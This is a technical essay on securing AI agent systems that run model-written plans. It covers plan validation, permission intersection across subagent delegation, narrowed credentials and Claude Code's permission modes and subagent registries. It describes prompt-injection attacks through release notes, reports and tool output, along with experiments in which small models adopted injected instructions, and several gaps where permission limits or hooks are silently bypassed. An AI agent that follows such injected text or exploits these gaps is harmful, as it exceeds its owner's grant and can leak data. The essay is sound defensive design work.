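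Ignoring a field can also be a safety measure. Claude Code ignores the old `mode` input, which let its model request a permission mode, and it ignores `permissionMode` in subagents that come from plugins, which are packages from other developers. Both fields could grant authority. But Claude Code also ignores hooks in plugin subagents, and hooks can restrict what a subagent does. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a database subagent has a hook that runs a script before every shell command and blocks any query that would write to the database. If someone moved that definition into a plugin unchanged, Claude Code would ignore the hook, but the subagent would keep its shell access. Anthropic tells plugin authors to put hooks in a separate file in the plugin.

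Rejecting unknown fields is safer than ignoring them, because a runtime can't determine from the name whether a field was meant to grant something or take something away. Ignoring them lets older software read files written for newer versions, which is useful for settings files that people share and keep for years. This compatibility matters much less for a plan that a model has just written for one particular runtime and can rewrite after an error. The runtime still has to limit retries, and its error message should list the permitted fields without relaxing the limits on any of them.

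### A JSON graph can be checked whole

DagNats, a small workflow engine, shows the appeal of a narrow plan format and how easy it is to leave part of it unchecked. In its *Planner Pattern*, a language model returns a JSON graph in which each step has an ID, a task type, its dependencies and, optionally, an input. A task type refers to code that a developer registered earlier. The examples have no fields for permission modes, models or directories, so the planner has no obvious place to write a privileged option.

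According to DagNats' *Planner Steps*, before any generated step runs, the engine checks the number of steps and the graph depth, looks for cycles and ID clashes, and verifies that each task type is on a list called `AllowedTasks`. It also puts the planner's ID in front of each new step's ID, so `edit` from a planner called `plan` becomes `plan.edit` and can't collide with a developer-defined step. One planner can add at most 100 steps, a whole run at most 500, and no chain of dependencies can be deeper than 10. If a check fails, the planner step fails and the engine may retry it.

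None of the listed checks covers task inputs. The search query in the sample plan, "auth handler", is harmless, but if a developer wrote a `code-edit` task that takes a file path, a plan could pass every listed check and still name a file outside the project. The developer's own code would have to catch that. Leaving out `AllowedTasks` also permits every registered task type, although DagNats describes the list as critical for safety. If the default were instead an empty list that permitted no tasks, the omission would cause an error on the first run.

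Checking the whole graph before any step runs means that a rejected plan has no side effects. For example, if the third step names an agent that doesn't exist, the check rejects the plan before the first two steps run, so nobody has to clean up after them.

### A script has to be checked call by call

Reading a workflow script in advance may settle neither how many agents it will start nor which options they will get. A script can build an option from pieces or choose it from a list that an agent returned. A scan for forbidden words would miss many of these cases, so the check has to run when the script calls `agent()` and the actual values exist:

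```python
def agent(prompt, options):
    require_known_fields(options, {"label", "schema", "subagent"})
    entry = registry.subagents[options.subagent]
    require(run.agents_so_far < 30)
    run.agents_so_far += 1
    return start(prompt, freeze(entry.settings), options.schema)
```

This works only if the script can't affect the outside world in any other way. Claude Code's workflow scripts meet that condition because they have no file or shell access of their own. A script that contains `import()`, which loads more JavaScript while the script is running, also fails before the run begins. The session's permission rules also apply to every agent's tool calls.

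The caps apply even when the number of agents can't be counted in advance. Anthropic limits each run to 1,000 agents to stop runaway loops. By default, it also allows at most 16 agents to run at the same time, or fewer on a machine with few processors, and users can set this concurrency limit anywhere from 1 to 256. These caps restrict only the number of agents, so a script can stay within them while giving a single agent far too much authority. They also limit total usage only loosely. Claude Code shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens (the units of text that models are billed by), but the run continues.

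Workflow scripts also can't read the clock or generate random numbers. `Date.now()`, `Math.random()` and `new Date()` without an argument all throw an error, because their changing values would interfere with recovery. When someone relaunches a stopped run, Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they started and reuses the saved result of each completed one until it reaches an agent whose prompt has changed. It then reruns that agent and every later one. A timestamp in the first agent's prompt would differ on each launch, so the whole run would start over. A script that needs the date can receive it as an input.

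The ban also makes scripts easier to check, because a script makes the same calls whenever its inputs and agent results are the same. An investigator can therefore replay a run and see why it started a given agent. The script can't read the clock itself to behave well during a trial and differently after a certain date. But it can still branch on what its agents return, and an agent with a shell can look up the time.

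If each call is checked only when it runs and the fifth is refused, the first four agents will already have edited files. The script may also continue after the failure. In a batch, Claude Code returns an empty value for an agent that stalled on every attempt. Anthropic's sample script, which audits a project's routes for missing authentication checks, filters out empty values before it returns, so a route whose agent stalled is missing from the final list. A runtime that refuses an agent on policy grounds should stop the run, or at least report the refusal in a way the script cannot suppress.

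### Read-only agents and declared writes

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on GitHub's automation service, a person writes a workflow file that declares what the agent may read and which kinds of change it may ask for. The model doesn't write the stages of the run. In a simple example from GitHub, the file grants read access to the repository's code and allows two operations, creating an issue and adding a comment.

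A compiler then checks the file and turns it into a fixed sequence of jobs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler validates field names and types and pins outside components to exact versions. Its strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent, wildcard network domains and deprecated fields. The compiler is ordinary trusted software, and it finishes before the agent reads anything.

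The agent runs with read-only permissions on the repository. To request a pull request, it calls a tool that checks the request against a schema and adds it to a file, without changing anything on GitHub yet. GitHub calls such requests safe outputs. After the agent finishes, a separate job uses a language model to check the file and the agent's patches for leaked secrets and malicious code. If that job finds no problem, further jobs carry out the requests, each with only the permission its operation needs.

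For the httpkit upgrade, this removes the need for a publishing agent with a token. One agent edits a private copy of the code, runs the tests and declares a single pull request. The owner can cap the number of pull requests at one. Instructions hidden in the release notes might change the contents of that pull request, but the agent has no credential for pushing to another repository. The job that has such a credential executes only declared operations of permitted types.

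This check happens after the agent has read untrusted text, when it is least certain that the planner will behave well. It works because the agent's requests are data, such as a JSON plan, and a program can inspect all of them before acting on any. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes a similar protection for the compiled configuration. The compiler computes a hash of the configuration and the runtime checks it before execution, so that nobody can change a limit of one to unlimited in between without being detected. An attacker who controls the source repository can still change the workflow itself.

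The specification also acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. The job that looks for malicious patches uses a language model, so it can miss one. As an exception to read-only permissions, a workflow can have `id-token: write`, which doesn't allow changes to the repository but lets the workflow request a short-lived token for signing in to a cloud provider such as AWS. The provider's settings determine what that token can do. The compiler doesn't control those settings and only prints a reminder to check them.

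Deferring the writes makes some tasks awkward, because the agent never sees the result of a change it requested. For example, an agent that requests a new issue and a comment mentioning that issue has no issue number to put in the comment. GitHub solves this case with temporary IDs, which the later job replaces with real numbers. A task that depends on how somebody answers the new issue needs a second run. The design is better suited to jobs that a person can describe once and run repeatedly than to a developer's one-off request.

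### What fixing the plan early protects

Besides validating what a plan contains, a system can control when the planner writes it, which is the idea behind plan-then-execute. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the strict form, in which a language model turns the user's request into a program before anything interacts with the environment. An interpreter then runs the program. Outside text can only become the value of a variable, so it can't add a step.

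According to the same paper, such designs have so far worked only where the set of possible actions is small and their side effects are known in advance. A shell allows almost any action, and the side effects are hard to predict, so the guarantee for the httpkit plan covers little beyond the order of its three steps.

Even when a program is fixed, an attacker can tamper with the data that flows through it. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website puts a malicious payload into the report. The agents follow the plan exactly, and the chief executive receives the payload from a trusted sender. The damage could be worse if the report also supplied the recipient's address.

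A check before the run can't catch this, because the dangerous value doesn't exist yet. The runtime has to repeat step 6 of the procedure whenever one step's output becomes another step's input. Restricting what those outputs can contain also helps. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest a quarantined model that reads the outside text and returns only structured data. In the upgrade job, the test agent could return a count of failures and a list of test names, which the runtime compares with the tests that exist in the repository. The agent that repairs the code also needs error messages, which don't fit that format, so some free text still has to be passed on. The owner should limit the tools of any agent that receives it.

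Some tasks don't allow a fixed plan. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) sorts web tasks by how much they need a model while running. Tasks that need none, such as a scripted purchase through a trusted interface, are safe from prompt injection by design. In others, a model processes data but can't call tools, so outside text can influence the result but can't add an action. The remaining tasks get their plan from the data, as when a user asks an agent to read their email and complete every action item in it. An attacker can add an action item by emailing that user.

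Replanning moves an ordinary task into that last group. Suppose the upgrade fails because the new version of httpkit needs a newer compiler. The system usually sends the history of completed steps back to the planner and asks for a revised plan, as in the replanning step that Del Rosario and colleagues describe. But the history contains text from the release notes and from agents that have read them, so the planner writes the revised plan after seeing the material that early planning kept from it.

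*Kaer* (2026) proposes to restrict what the planner learns about a failure. Agents can report only conditions from a fixed list that the developers wrote before deployment, and the system limits the repairs. For the upgrade job, the list might contain four codes: tests failed, package not found, write refused, and timed out. An attacker who controls the agent can choose a false code, which passes at most two bits of information to the planner, but can't send the planner free text. The restriction also keeps the planner from learning about the compiler. One way to mitigate this is to send the code to the planner and the full error message to the next editing agent, which needs the detail and has a fixed tool grant.

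The revised plan should go through `check_plan` like the original, and its agents should count towards the same total for the run. The owner can limit a repair to subagents that appeared in the first plan. A failed test could then lead to another round with the editor, but never to an agent that the original request didn't require.

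## Tool grants and permission modes

The checking procedure fills in every privileged option from the owner's registry, but a registry entry is only one of the limits on a subagent. An administrator may have banned a command across the company, the person who started the session may have switched off web access, and the plan may specify narrower permissions than the registry allows. The runtime has to combine these limits correctly, or one can cancel another.

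### Combining limits by intersection

The safe rule is that a subagent may make a call only if every limit allows it. Four limits matter here. E is the owner's envelope, meaning the most authority the owner lets any agent hold. P is what the parent (the agent or session that starts the subagent) may do, D is what the subagent's definition allows, and R is what the plan requests. The subagent's effective permissions are then:

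effective permissions = E ∩ P ∩ D ∩ R

An intersection contains only what all its sets share, so the result stays inside E ∩ P ∩ D no matter what the planner writes in R. Plans can therefore safely have a `tools` field again, because the field can only remove tools. If a plan omits the field, the runtime skips R and grants the tools in E ∩ P ∩ D.

Take the upgrade step of the httpkit plan, and suppose the planner has read some misleading release notes and requests six tools for the editor:

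| Tool | Envelope | Parent | `editor` definition | Plan's request | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read files | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| edit files | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| `npm install` | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |
| `npm test` | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| fetch web pages | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| `git push` | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| `npm publish` | no | no | yes | yes | no |

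The editor gets three of the six tool grants. It can't fetch web pages because the user turned that off for the session, and it can't push because pushing is the publisher's job. The definition still lists `npm publish` from when the owner let agents release packages, but the envelope no longer does. The plan also leaves out `npm test`, which the editor could otherwise have had.

The envelope matters when the owner tightens it during a run, or when a bug has given the parent more than the envelope allows. Otherwise it may be redundant, since a parent that stays within it can't pass on anything outside it.

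Tool grants often contain patterns, such as any command that starts with `npm`, and working out where two patterns overlap can be awkward. The runtime can avoid this by testing each call against each limit:

```python
def permits(call, limits):
    return all(limit.permits(call) for limit in limits)
```

Permission modes can be combined in a similar way. A mode denies a call, requires a person's approval, or allows it. For each call, the runtime should apply the strictest outcome that any limit gives. Suppose the session allows edits and requires approval for shell commands, while the subagent's definition denies edits and allows shell commands. The subagent then can't edit, and it needs approval before running a shell command. Picking the stricter mode by name wouldn't work, because neither is stricter for every call.

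The drawback of intersection is that a parent needs every permission that any of its subagents will use. A coordinator that never pushes anything must still hold push permission so that the publisher it starts can push. In a plan-running system, the owner can avoid this by treating the runtime as the parent. Because the runtime is trusted code, it can start the publisher with a grant from the envelope while the planner holds only reading tools.

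### How one replacement breaks the rule

If the runtime replaces the parent's permissions with the subagent's definition, the editor's tools become E ∩ D ∩ R. The editor then has the same three tools plus web access, which the user switched off for this session. If the plan's request replaces the definition instead, each subagent gets E ∩ P ∩ R, so the agent that reads the release notes can push code.

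The agent library deepagents, from the company LangChain, works in the first of these ways for file access. According to LangChain, a subagent inherits its parent's file rules by default, but any list in the subagent's own specification replaces the parent's rules entirely. The library uses the first rule that matches a call, and it allows calls that match no rule. Together, these choices can turn an attempt to restrict a subagent into a wider grant:

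```python
main_agent_rules = [
    FilesystemPermission(operations=["read", "write"],
                         paths=["/work/shop/secrets/**"], mode="deny"),
]

test_runner_rules = [
    FilesystemPermission(operations=["write"], paths=["/**"], mode="deny"),
]
```

The main agent can't open the secrets folder. The developer wants the test runner subagent to be even more limited, so its permission list denies all writing. But that list has no rule about reading, so the test runner can read secrets that its parent can't read.

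Joining the two lists doesn't reliably fix this, because the order of the rules matters. If the parent's list begins with a rule that allows writing under `/work/shop`, the library stops there and never reaches the test runner's ban. To get an intersection, the developer would have to evaluate the lists separately and require both to allow the call.

Developers write these lists in code, so a planner can't exploit the replacement by writing a field. LangChain documents this behavior, and developers can use it to deliberately give a subagent more access than its parent. The main risk is that a developer will assume a new restriction adds to the old ones when it actually replaces them. The rules also cover only the library's built-in file tools, not custom tools, tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services), or sandboxes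 where the agent can run shell commands.

### Why authority can't grow along a chain

Subagents may start their own subagents, so the rule has to hold over several delegations. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) use the established term "attenuation" for the requirement that each delegation in a chain must be narrower in scope than the one before.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, turn attenuation into conditions that a program outside the language model can check. In their system, a grant records who holds it, its purpose, and whether anyone has revoked it. It also lists the labels of the data its holder may move, the operations the holder may perform, and the sinks, meaning the places where data may go, such as an email address or a repository. Finally, it has a depth, which is the number of further handovers allowed. A monitor lets a parent with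 grant G_p create a child with grant G_c only if all of these hold:

- purpose(G_c) ⪯ purpose(G_p), meaning the same purpose or a part of it, as `upgrade/edit` is part of `upgrade`
- labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p)
- operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p)
- sinks(G_c) ⊆ sinks(G_p)
- depth(G_c) < depth(G_p)

The monitor also refuses if the parent's grant has depth zero or is no longer active.

For the httpkit job, the main agent might hold the purpose `upgrade`, the label `shop.source`, the operations read, edit, run and push, and a depth of 1. Its sinks are the working copy and the shop repository. It can create an editor for `upgrade/edit` that can't push and can write only to the working copy. The editor's depth is 0, so it can't create helpers. If the main agent tries to create a publisher that also posts to a mailing list, the monitor rejects the grant before the publisher starts.

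The proof that authority can't grow is a short induction. Let G₀ be the grant from the owner and Gₙ the grant after n handovers. The claim is that the purpose, labels, operations and sinks of Gₙ all lie within those of G₀.

1. For n = 0, the two grants are the same, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds for Gₙ. The monitor creates Gₙ₊₁ only if its sets are subsets of those of Gₙ, which are themselves subsets of those of G₀. A subset of a subset is a subset, so the sets of Gₙ₊₁ lie within those of G₀. The same reasoning works for purposes, since a part of a part belongs to the whole.

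Depth is a whole number that falls with every handover, so the chain also has to end. Before each action, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant, that the purpose, operation, labels and sink are within it, and that nobody has revoked it or any grant above it. Every action that passes is therefore within what the owner granted. This holds even if several subagents collude, because their combined grants are still a subset of their parent's.

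The result is older than language models. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) states a similar theorem, "no authority amplification", for agent skills (third-party add-ons). The theorem builds on capability security, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that resource.

The proof holds regardless of how the models behave, but only if every action goes through the monitor and the owner's first grant is right.

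### What the DelegateGuard experiments found

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows, including contract summaries and code review, each with one legitimate destination for its data. They hid malicious instructions in tool output, shared memory or messages between agents. The instructions told an agent to send data elsewhere, to create a more powerful delegate, or to act after the user had revoked the task. There were 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate action.

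The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The paper acknowledges that this only confirms that the code works as intended, because every attack required something outside the grant. When two small open models were given the injected instructions, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. The monitor blocked all of these proposals. Current planners are much stronger than these models and may resist more often, but the monitor's decisions would be the same.

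Complete workflows gave a less flattering picture. These figures come from scripted agents, which ran each workflow with and without an attack:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on where labelled data may flow | 20% | 100% |
| Blocking any output that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
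| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of destinations. But it blocked all ten further cases of a kind that such a list can't handle, while the list let them all through. In five of these, an agent tried to finish its work after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination.

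Cancellation matters a lot for plans because their steps wait in a queue. If someone stops the httpkit run while the publisher is waiting for the tests, revoking the main agent's grant also cancels the publisher's. With a fixed list, the publisher could still push when its turn came.

In a test with longer conversations, Qwen2.5-7B agents leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. When the monitor blocked an action, it returned the reason so that the agent could correct the action, but in one email task the model tried the same forbidden transmission again. All nine remaining leaks came from the code review workflow, where the legitimate destination is a comment that outsiders can read.

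The researchers also introduced mistakes into the owner's first grant. Adding a single outside destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, and the other 15 failed only because the user had already revoked the task. Leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Granting an extra operation or a greater depth did not change the results in this benchmark. An owner with limited time to review a registry should therefore start with the places where each agent can send data.

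### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the remaining leaks are unavoidable for any monitor of this kind. A monitor that ignores the content of a message has to treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret the same way. So whenever an agent is allowed to write somewhere outsiders can read, there is some run in which the monitor lets it publish a secret.

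For the httpkit job, the publisher is allowed to read the repository and open a pull request. If the repository is public and an untracked configuration file contains a password, the publisher could copy the password into the pull request's description. The intersection rule would not prevent this, because both actions are on the publisher's list and the rule is applied to each call separately.

Dividing the work between agents doesn't solve this by itself. The editor could read the password and mention it in its report, and the publisher could then post the report. Data labels should catch this if they stay attached to the data. In DelegateGuard's design, trusted connectors attach the labels, but the researchers' tougher tests let the acting agent declare which labels it was moving, so an agent could send a secret and declare no labels.

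Checking the content of outgoing messages is another option, but the content filter in these tests blocked four of the five kinds of legitimate task. Breaking up the combination is often easier for the owner, for example by keeping passwords out of any folder an agent in the run can read.

### Credentials that are broader than the grant

Limiting the publisher's tools to the shop repository doesn't narrow a company-wide access token like the one in the earlier example. The tool list restricts what the agent can do through the runtime, but the server will still accept any request the token authorizes. If the editor's shell has access to the same token, a malicious package could read it during `npm install` and use it to contact GitHub directly, with no further tool call for the runtime to check.

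*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated 2,000 random delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent with the shared credential could reach all 8,100 actions every time. With a token narrowed at each handover, it could reach 1.5 on average. Both figures follow from the simulation's design, which gives the shared credential access to every action. The simulation mostly illustrates that the damage from a shared credential grows with the size of the system, unlike the damage from a narrow one.

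In one proposed design, a broker exchanges the token at every handover for one that has less authority, expires quickly and is tied to the agent receiving it. A signature prevents agents from removing the restrictions. The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to.

Dantuluri and Sundi also looked for such protection in three popular agent frameworks and found none built in. They ran a test in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access, so they have an interest in finding a gap. However, the frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, and a developer can easily check what they do by default.

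Narrow tokens can be hard to get. Ibrahim and Li explain that OAuth, the usual standard for letting an application act for a user, wasn't designed for agents that delegate to other agents. Each delegation needs another nested token, and nobody can change a token's contents after it is issued. An owner who can't get a narrow token can instead keep the credential away from the agents and let trusted code use it, as GitHub does with safe outputs.

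### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes roughly as follows:

| Mode | What happens to a call |
|---|---|
| `default` (Manual) | Reading in the working directory goes ahead, and Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network access |
| `acceptEdits` | Edits and common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` also go ahead inside the working directory |
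| `plan` | Claude can explore and write a plan, but can't edit source files until the user approves it |
| `auto` | A classifier reviews most calls that would otherwise need a person's approval |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies any call that would normally cause a prompt |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything goes ahead without a prompt |

A few actions, such as deleting the home directory, still trigger a prompt or a denial in `bypassPermissions` mode, although users can now turn off that prompt. Deny rules, which an owner or administrator writes in a settings file, also apply in every mode. They are the closest thing Claude Code has to an envelope, but they match commands as written, so a rule against `git push` may not stop a script that pushes.

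Claude Code restricts how its most permissive modes can be turned on. It ignores `auto` or `bypassPermissions` when a project's own settings files set them, so a cloned repository can't switch off the permission prompts. A user also can't enter `bypassPermissions` during a session unless they enabled it at the start. These restrictions address the weakness seen in Amp, whose agent could edit the settings meant to limit it.

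Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's ban on edits if someone starts an interactive terminal session with `bypassPermissions` available and then switches to `plan`. Claude still has instructions not to edit, but an edit it attempts will usually go through without a prompt.

### When a subagent's own mode counts

The owner can set a `permissionMode` in a subagent's definition. Whether it has any effect depends on the mode of the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*:

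| Main conversation | Mode the subagent runs in |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | The main conversation's mode; Claude Code ignores the subagent's setting |
| `plan` | `plan`, whatever the definition contains |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | The subagent's setting, except `bypassPermissions`, or `auto` where that mode is unavailable |

A subagent with no setting inherits the main conversation's mode. Members of agent teams, a separate feature, follow different rules in plan mode.

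These rules differ from an intersection in both directions. Suppose the owner gives the httpkit test runner `dontAsk` and approves only `npm test` in advance, so that any other action needing approval is denied. This works in a Manual session. In an `acceptEdits` session, Claude Code ignores the setting, and the test runner can edit files without asking if it has the editing tools. An intersection would apply the stricter outcome to each call.

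A subagent can also have more freedom than its parent. If the main conversation is in `dontAsk` and a subagent's definition contains `acceptEdits`, the subagent can make edits that Claude Code would refuse in the main conversation. This isn't attenuation, though it may be what the owner wants, since the definition is normally the owner's file.

The exception for `bypassPermissions`, added in Claude Code version 2.1.267, does follow the intersection rule, because a subagent can skip prompts this way only if the main conversation does. Plan mode also combines two limits properly in one case. If the main conversation is in `plan` and the subagent is set to `dontAsk`, the subagent stays in plan mode, and Claude Code denies any action that plan mode would have asked about.

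Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code's interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in `auto` mode unless someone has chosen another. As a result, Claude Code ignores `permissionMode` in most people's subagent definitions, and those who set it before that version may not have noticed.

Tool lists are more dependable than modes. Claude Code starts with the tools available to the main conversation and removes those in `disallowedTools`. If the definition has a `tools` list, Claude Code then keeps only the tools on it. For most tools, this means a subagent gets a tool only if the parent has it and the definition allows it. This filtering also tends to remove too much rather than too little. For example, if the owner adds `Bash(git push *)` to `disallowedTools` to stop a subagent from pushing, Claude Code removes the whole shell tool.

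Some other fields can widen the result:

- **MCP servers.** The `mcpServers` field can connect a subagent to services that the main conversation can't use. Anthropic suggests this as a way to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation. An organisation's rules on permitted servers still apply, so the envelope holds even though the parent's limit doesn't.
- **Memory.** The `memory` field gives a subagent a folder for notes that last between conversations. It also turns on the tools for reading, writing and editing files. An owner who gives a code reviewer only reading tools and then adds memory has a reviewer with editing tools.

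A hook's script can restrict a tool's arguments as well as the tool itself. For the test runner, it could block every shell command except `npm test`. But if the user hasn't marked the project folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in that project's subagent definitions and still runs the subagents. On macOS and Linux, a hook also blocks nothing if its script isn't executable. In both cases the subagent can do things its definition was meant to block. A safer design would refuse to start it.

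### The mismatch that PromptArmor found

In June 2026, the documentation for Claude Code's dynamic workflows stated that a workflow's subagents would run in `acceptEdits`, whatever mode the user's session was in. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* (2026) reported that in version 2.1.168 the subagents instead inherited the session's mode, including `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. PromptArmor warned that subagents could therefore run shell commands, use the network and write to protected files without the approval that users expected.

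From version 2.1.160, according to Anthropic (2026), the promised mode, `acceptEdits`, asked before writing files that can run code, such as shell startup files and `.npmrc`. Only `bypassPermissions` approved such writes automatically. A user who had chosen `acceptEdits` for the main conversation might reasonably have believed that those prompts still applied to a workflow with a hundred agents.

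PromptArmor's post advertises its service, which monitors software vendors for this kind of problem, so the company has a reason to make the finding sound serious. But Anthropic's own documentation supports the main claim. Anthropic warns Agent SDK users that all subagents inherit the `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` and `auto` modes from their parent.

The promise no longer appears in the documentation. Anthropic now says workflow subagents use the session's permission rules and get their mode the same way as other subagents. So the current text describes much the same behaviour that PromptArmor observed, and a workflow started in `bypassPermissions` still runs its subagents in that mode. Anthropic's changelog entries from 30 October to 10 November 2026 don't mention the mismatch.

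The original promise that workflow subagents would always run in `acceptEdits` would also have broken the intersection rule. In a Manual session, where the user wants to approve each edit, the subagents would have had more freedom than the session that started them. Inheriting the session's mode is safer for that user but riskier for someone in `bypassPermissions`. Taking the stricter of the two outcomes for each call would have protected both users.

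People often choose a permissive mode because permission prompts hold up long runs. On 6 November, Anthropic added an alternative to Claude Code, a setting called `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`. The setting denies any call that would have waited for a person, in subagents as well as the main session, and the agent carries on without that call. The agent may then fail to finish its step, but it doesn't gain any authority while running unattended.

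These rules have changed several times within a few months, so an owner who depends on them should test the installed version. One simple test is to have a workflow subagent try a harmless command that should need approval and see whether a prompt appears.

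## Choosing subagents and models by name

A subagent's definition sets most of its permissions, so a planner that chooses a definition also chooses permissions. It does this with one word in the plan, and the effect of that word depends on files that someone else may have written or changed. A model's name is a simpler setting, but it also affects more than price.

### What a subagent's name includes

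In Claude Code, a definition for the httpkit publisher might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: publisher
description: Pushes a finished branch and opens a pull request.
tools: Read, Bash, mcp__github__*
model: haiku
permissionMode: dontAsk
mcpServers:
  - github
hooks:
  PreToolUse:
    - matcher: "Bash"
      hooks:
        - type: command
          command: "./scripts/only-git-push.sh"
---

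Check that the tests passed, then push the branch and open a pull request.
```

A plan that names `publisher` selects its prompt, tools, connection to GitHub's server, model, permission mode, and a script that checks every shell command. The `mcpServers` field can also hold a complete server definition instead of a name. Starting the subagent then connects that server, which may launch a new program on the user's machine.

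A subagent definition requires only `name` and `description`. Without a `tools` list, the subagent inherits every tool available to subagents, so one with a very short definition can be among the most powerful.

Claude also reads a subagent's description to decide when to delegate to it, and Anthropic suggests adding phrases such as "use proactively" to encourage delegation. Whoever writes a definition can therefore influence how often the planner picks that subagent and what it may do. This is useful when the owner writes the description, but less welcome when it comes from a cloned repository.

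If Claude starts a subagent without naming a type, the call uses the built-in general-purpose agent, which has every tool available to subagents. Developers who use the Agent SDK can remove the built-in agents with an environment variable, and Anthropic says that a call without a type then fails with an error. A runtime that executes plans should also treat a missing name as an error.

### A registry compared with inline definitions

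In the registry pattern, the owner writes the agent definitions and the planner chooses from a short list of names. The registry for the httpkit job has three entries: `editor`, `test-runner` and `publisher`. Alternatively, the planner can define agents inline, so that the plan contains each agent's prompt, tools and servers.

Inline definitions remove one of the four limits on effective permissions. If the planner writes both the definition and the request, only the owner's envelope and the parent's permissions still limit the subagent. In the earlier table of tool grants, both allowed the same five tools, so the planner could choose any of 31 combinations of at least one tool. One combination would let a single agent install new packages and push code, abilities the owner had deliberately split between the editor and the publisher. With a registry, the planner could choose from only three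 grants, each of which the owner has had a chance to review.

The main advantage of inline definitions is that the planner can tailor an agent to the task. A registry allows much of this too, because the `prompt` field is still free text. For example, the planner can tell the editor to concentrate on database code without giving it any new tools. But the planner can't invent a new combination of tools, so an unusual task may have to wait until the owner adds an entry.

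As a compromise, the owner's code can build a subagent's definition from a few parameters. In an example from Anthropic, the developer's program chooses a strictness level when it creates a security reviewer, and it uses a more capable model for strict reviews. A runtime could let the plan choose the level instead, provided that the owner's code decides what each level grants.

Models also write many registry entries. Anthropic's instructions for creating a subagent are to ask Claude for the file and then check that its settings match the request. If nobody checks, the entry is little different from an inline definition saved on disk.

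### Claude Code's limits on which subagents can run

An owner can build a closed registry in Claude Code by running the session as a coordinator. The following file, `agents.json`, defines the coordinator and the three agents that it may start:

```json
{
  "coordinator": {
    "description": "Plans a job and delegates its steps.",
    "prompt": "Split the job into steps and delegate each one.",
    "tools": ["Agent(editor, test-runner, publisher)", "Read"]
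  },
  "editor": {
    "description": "Changes code and installs packages.",
    "prompt": "Make the requested change and nothing else.",
    "tools": ["Read", "Edit", "Bash"]
  },
  "test-runner": {
    "description": "Runs the tests and reports failures.",
    "prompt": "Run the test suite. Do not fix anything.",
    "tools": ["Read", "Bash"]
  },
  "publisher": {
    "description": "Pushes a branch and opens a pull request.",
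    "prompt": "Push the branch and open a pull request.",
    "tools": ["Read", "Bash"]
  }
}
```

The owner then starts the job from a shell:

```bash
claude -p --agent coordinator --agents ./agents.json "Upgrade httpkit to version 3"
```

`Agent(editor, test-runner, publisher)` is an allowlist. The coordinator's prompt lists only these three types of subagent, and a request to start any other type fails. The owner's permission rules still have to restrict which shell commands the three agents can run.

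The allowlist works only for an agent that runs as the main thread through `claude --agent`. If the owner lets the editor start helpers and writes `Agent(test-runner)` in its tool list, Claude Code ignores the part in parentheses, so the editor can also start the publisher. This is misleading because the file appears to contain a limit that the runtime doesn't apply.

In the example, none of the three agents has the `Agent` tool, so none can start another agent. Anthropic recommends leaving the tool out for a reviewer that should stay read-only. Otherwise, an agent without editing tools could ask another agent to make the edit. An owner can also turn off nesting for the whole session by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` to 1, which leaves one layer of subagents below the main conversation instead of the usual three.

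An owner can instead block only the `publisher` subagent by adding `Agent(publisher)` to the `deny` list in a settings file. Denying `Agent` without a name stops all delegation through that tool.

A deny rule for one name is weaker than an allowlist because Claude Code identifies a subagent only by the `name` field in its definition. If someone copies the publisher's file and changes the name to `release-helper`, the rule doesn't match the copy. A deny list also allows new definitions by default, whereas an allowlist excludes them until the owner adds them.

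Forks also bypass the registry. A fork is a subagent that copies the conversation so far and receives exactly the same tools as its parent, without the narrower tool list, prompt or hooks of a registry entry. Since version 2.1.302, Claude has been able to start forks by default. Owners who want every step to use one of their own definitions can add `Agent(fork)` to the deny list.

### Which definition a name refers to

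Several people can define a subagent called `test-runner`. Claude Code then uses the definition from the location with the highest priority:

| Priority | Location | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed settings | The organisation's administrator |
| 2 | The `--agents` flag | Whoever starts the session |
| 3 | `.claude/agents/` in the project | Anyone who can change the repository |
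| 4 | `~/.claude/agents/` | The user |
| 5 | A plugin's `agents/` folder | The plugin's author |

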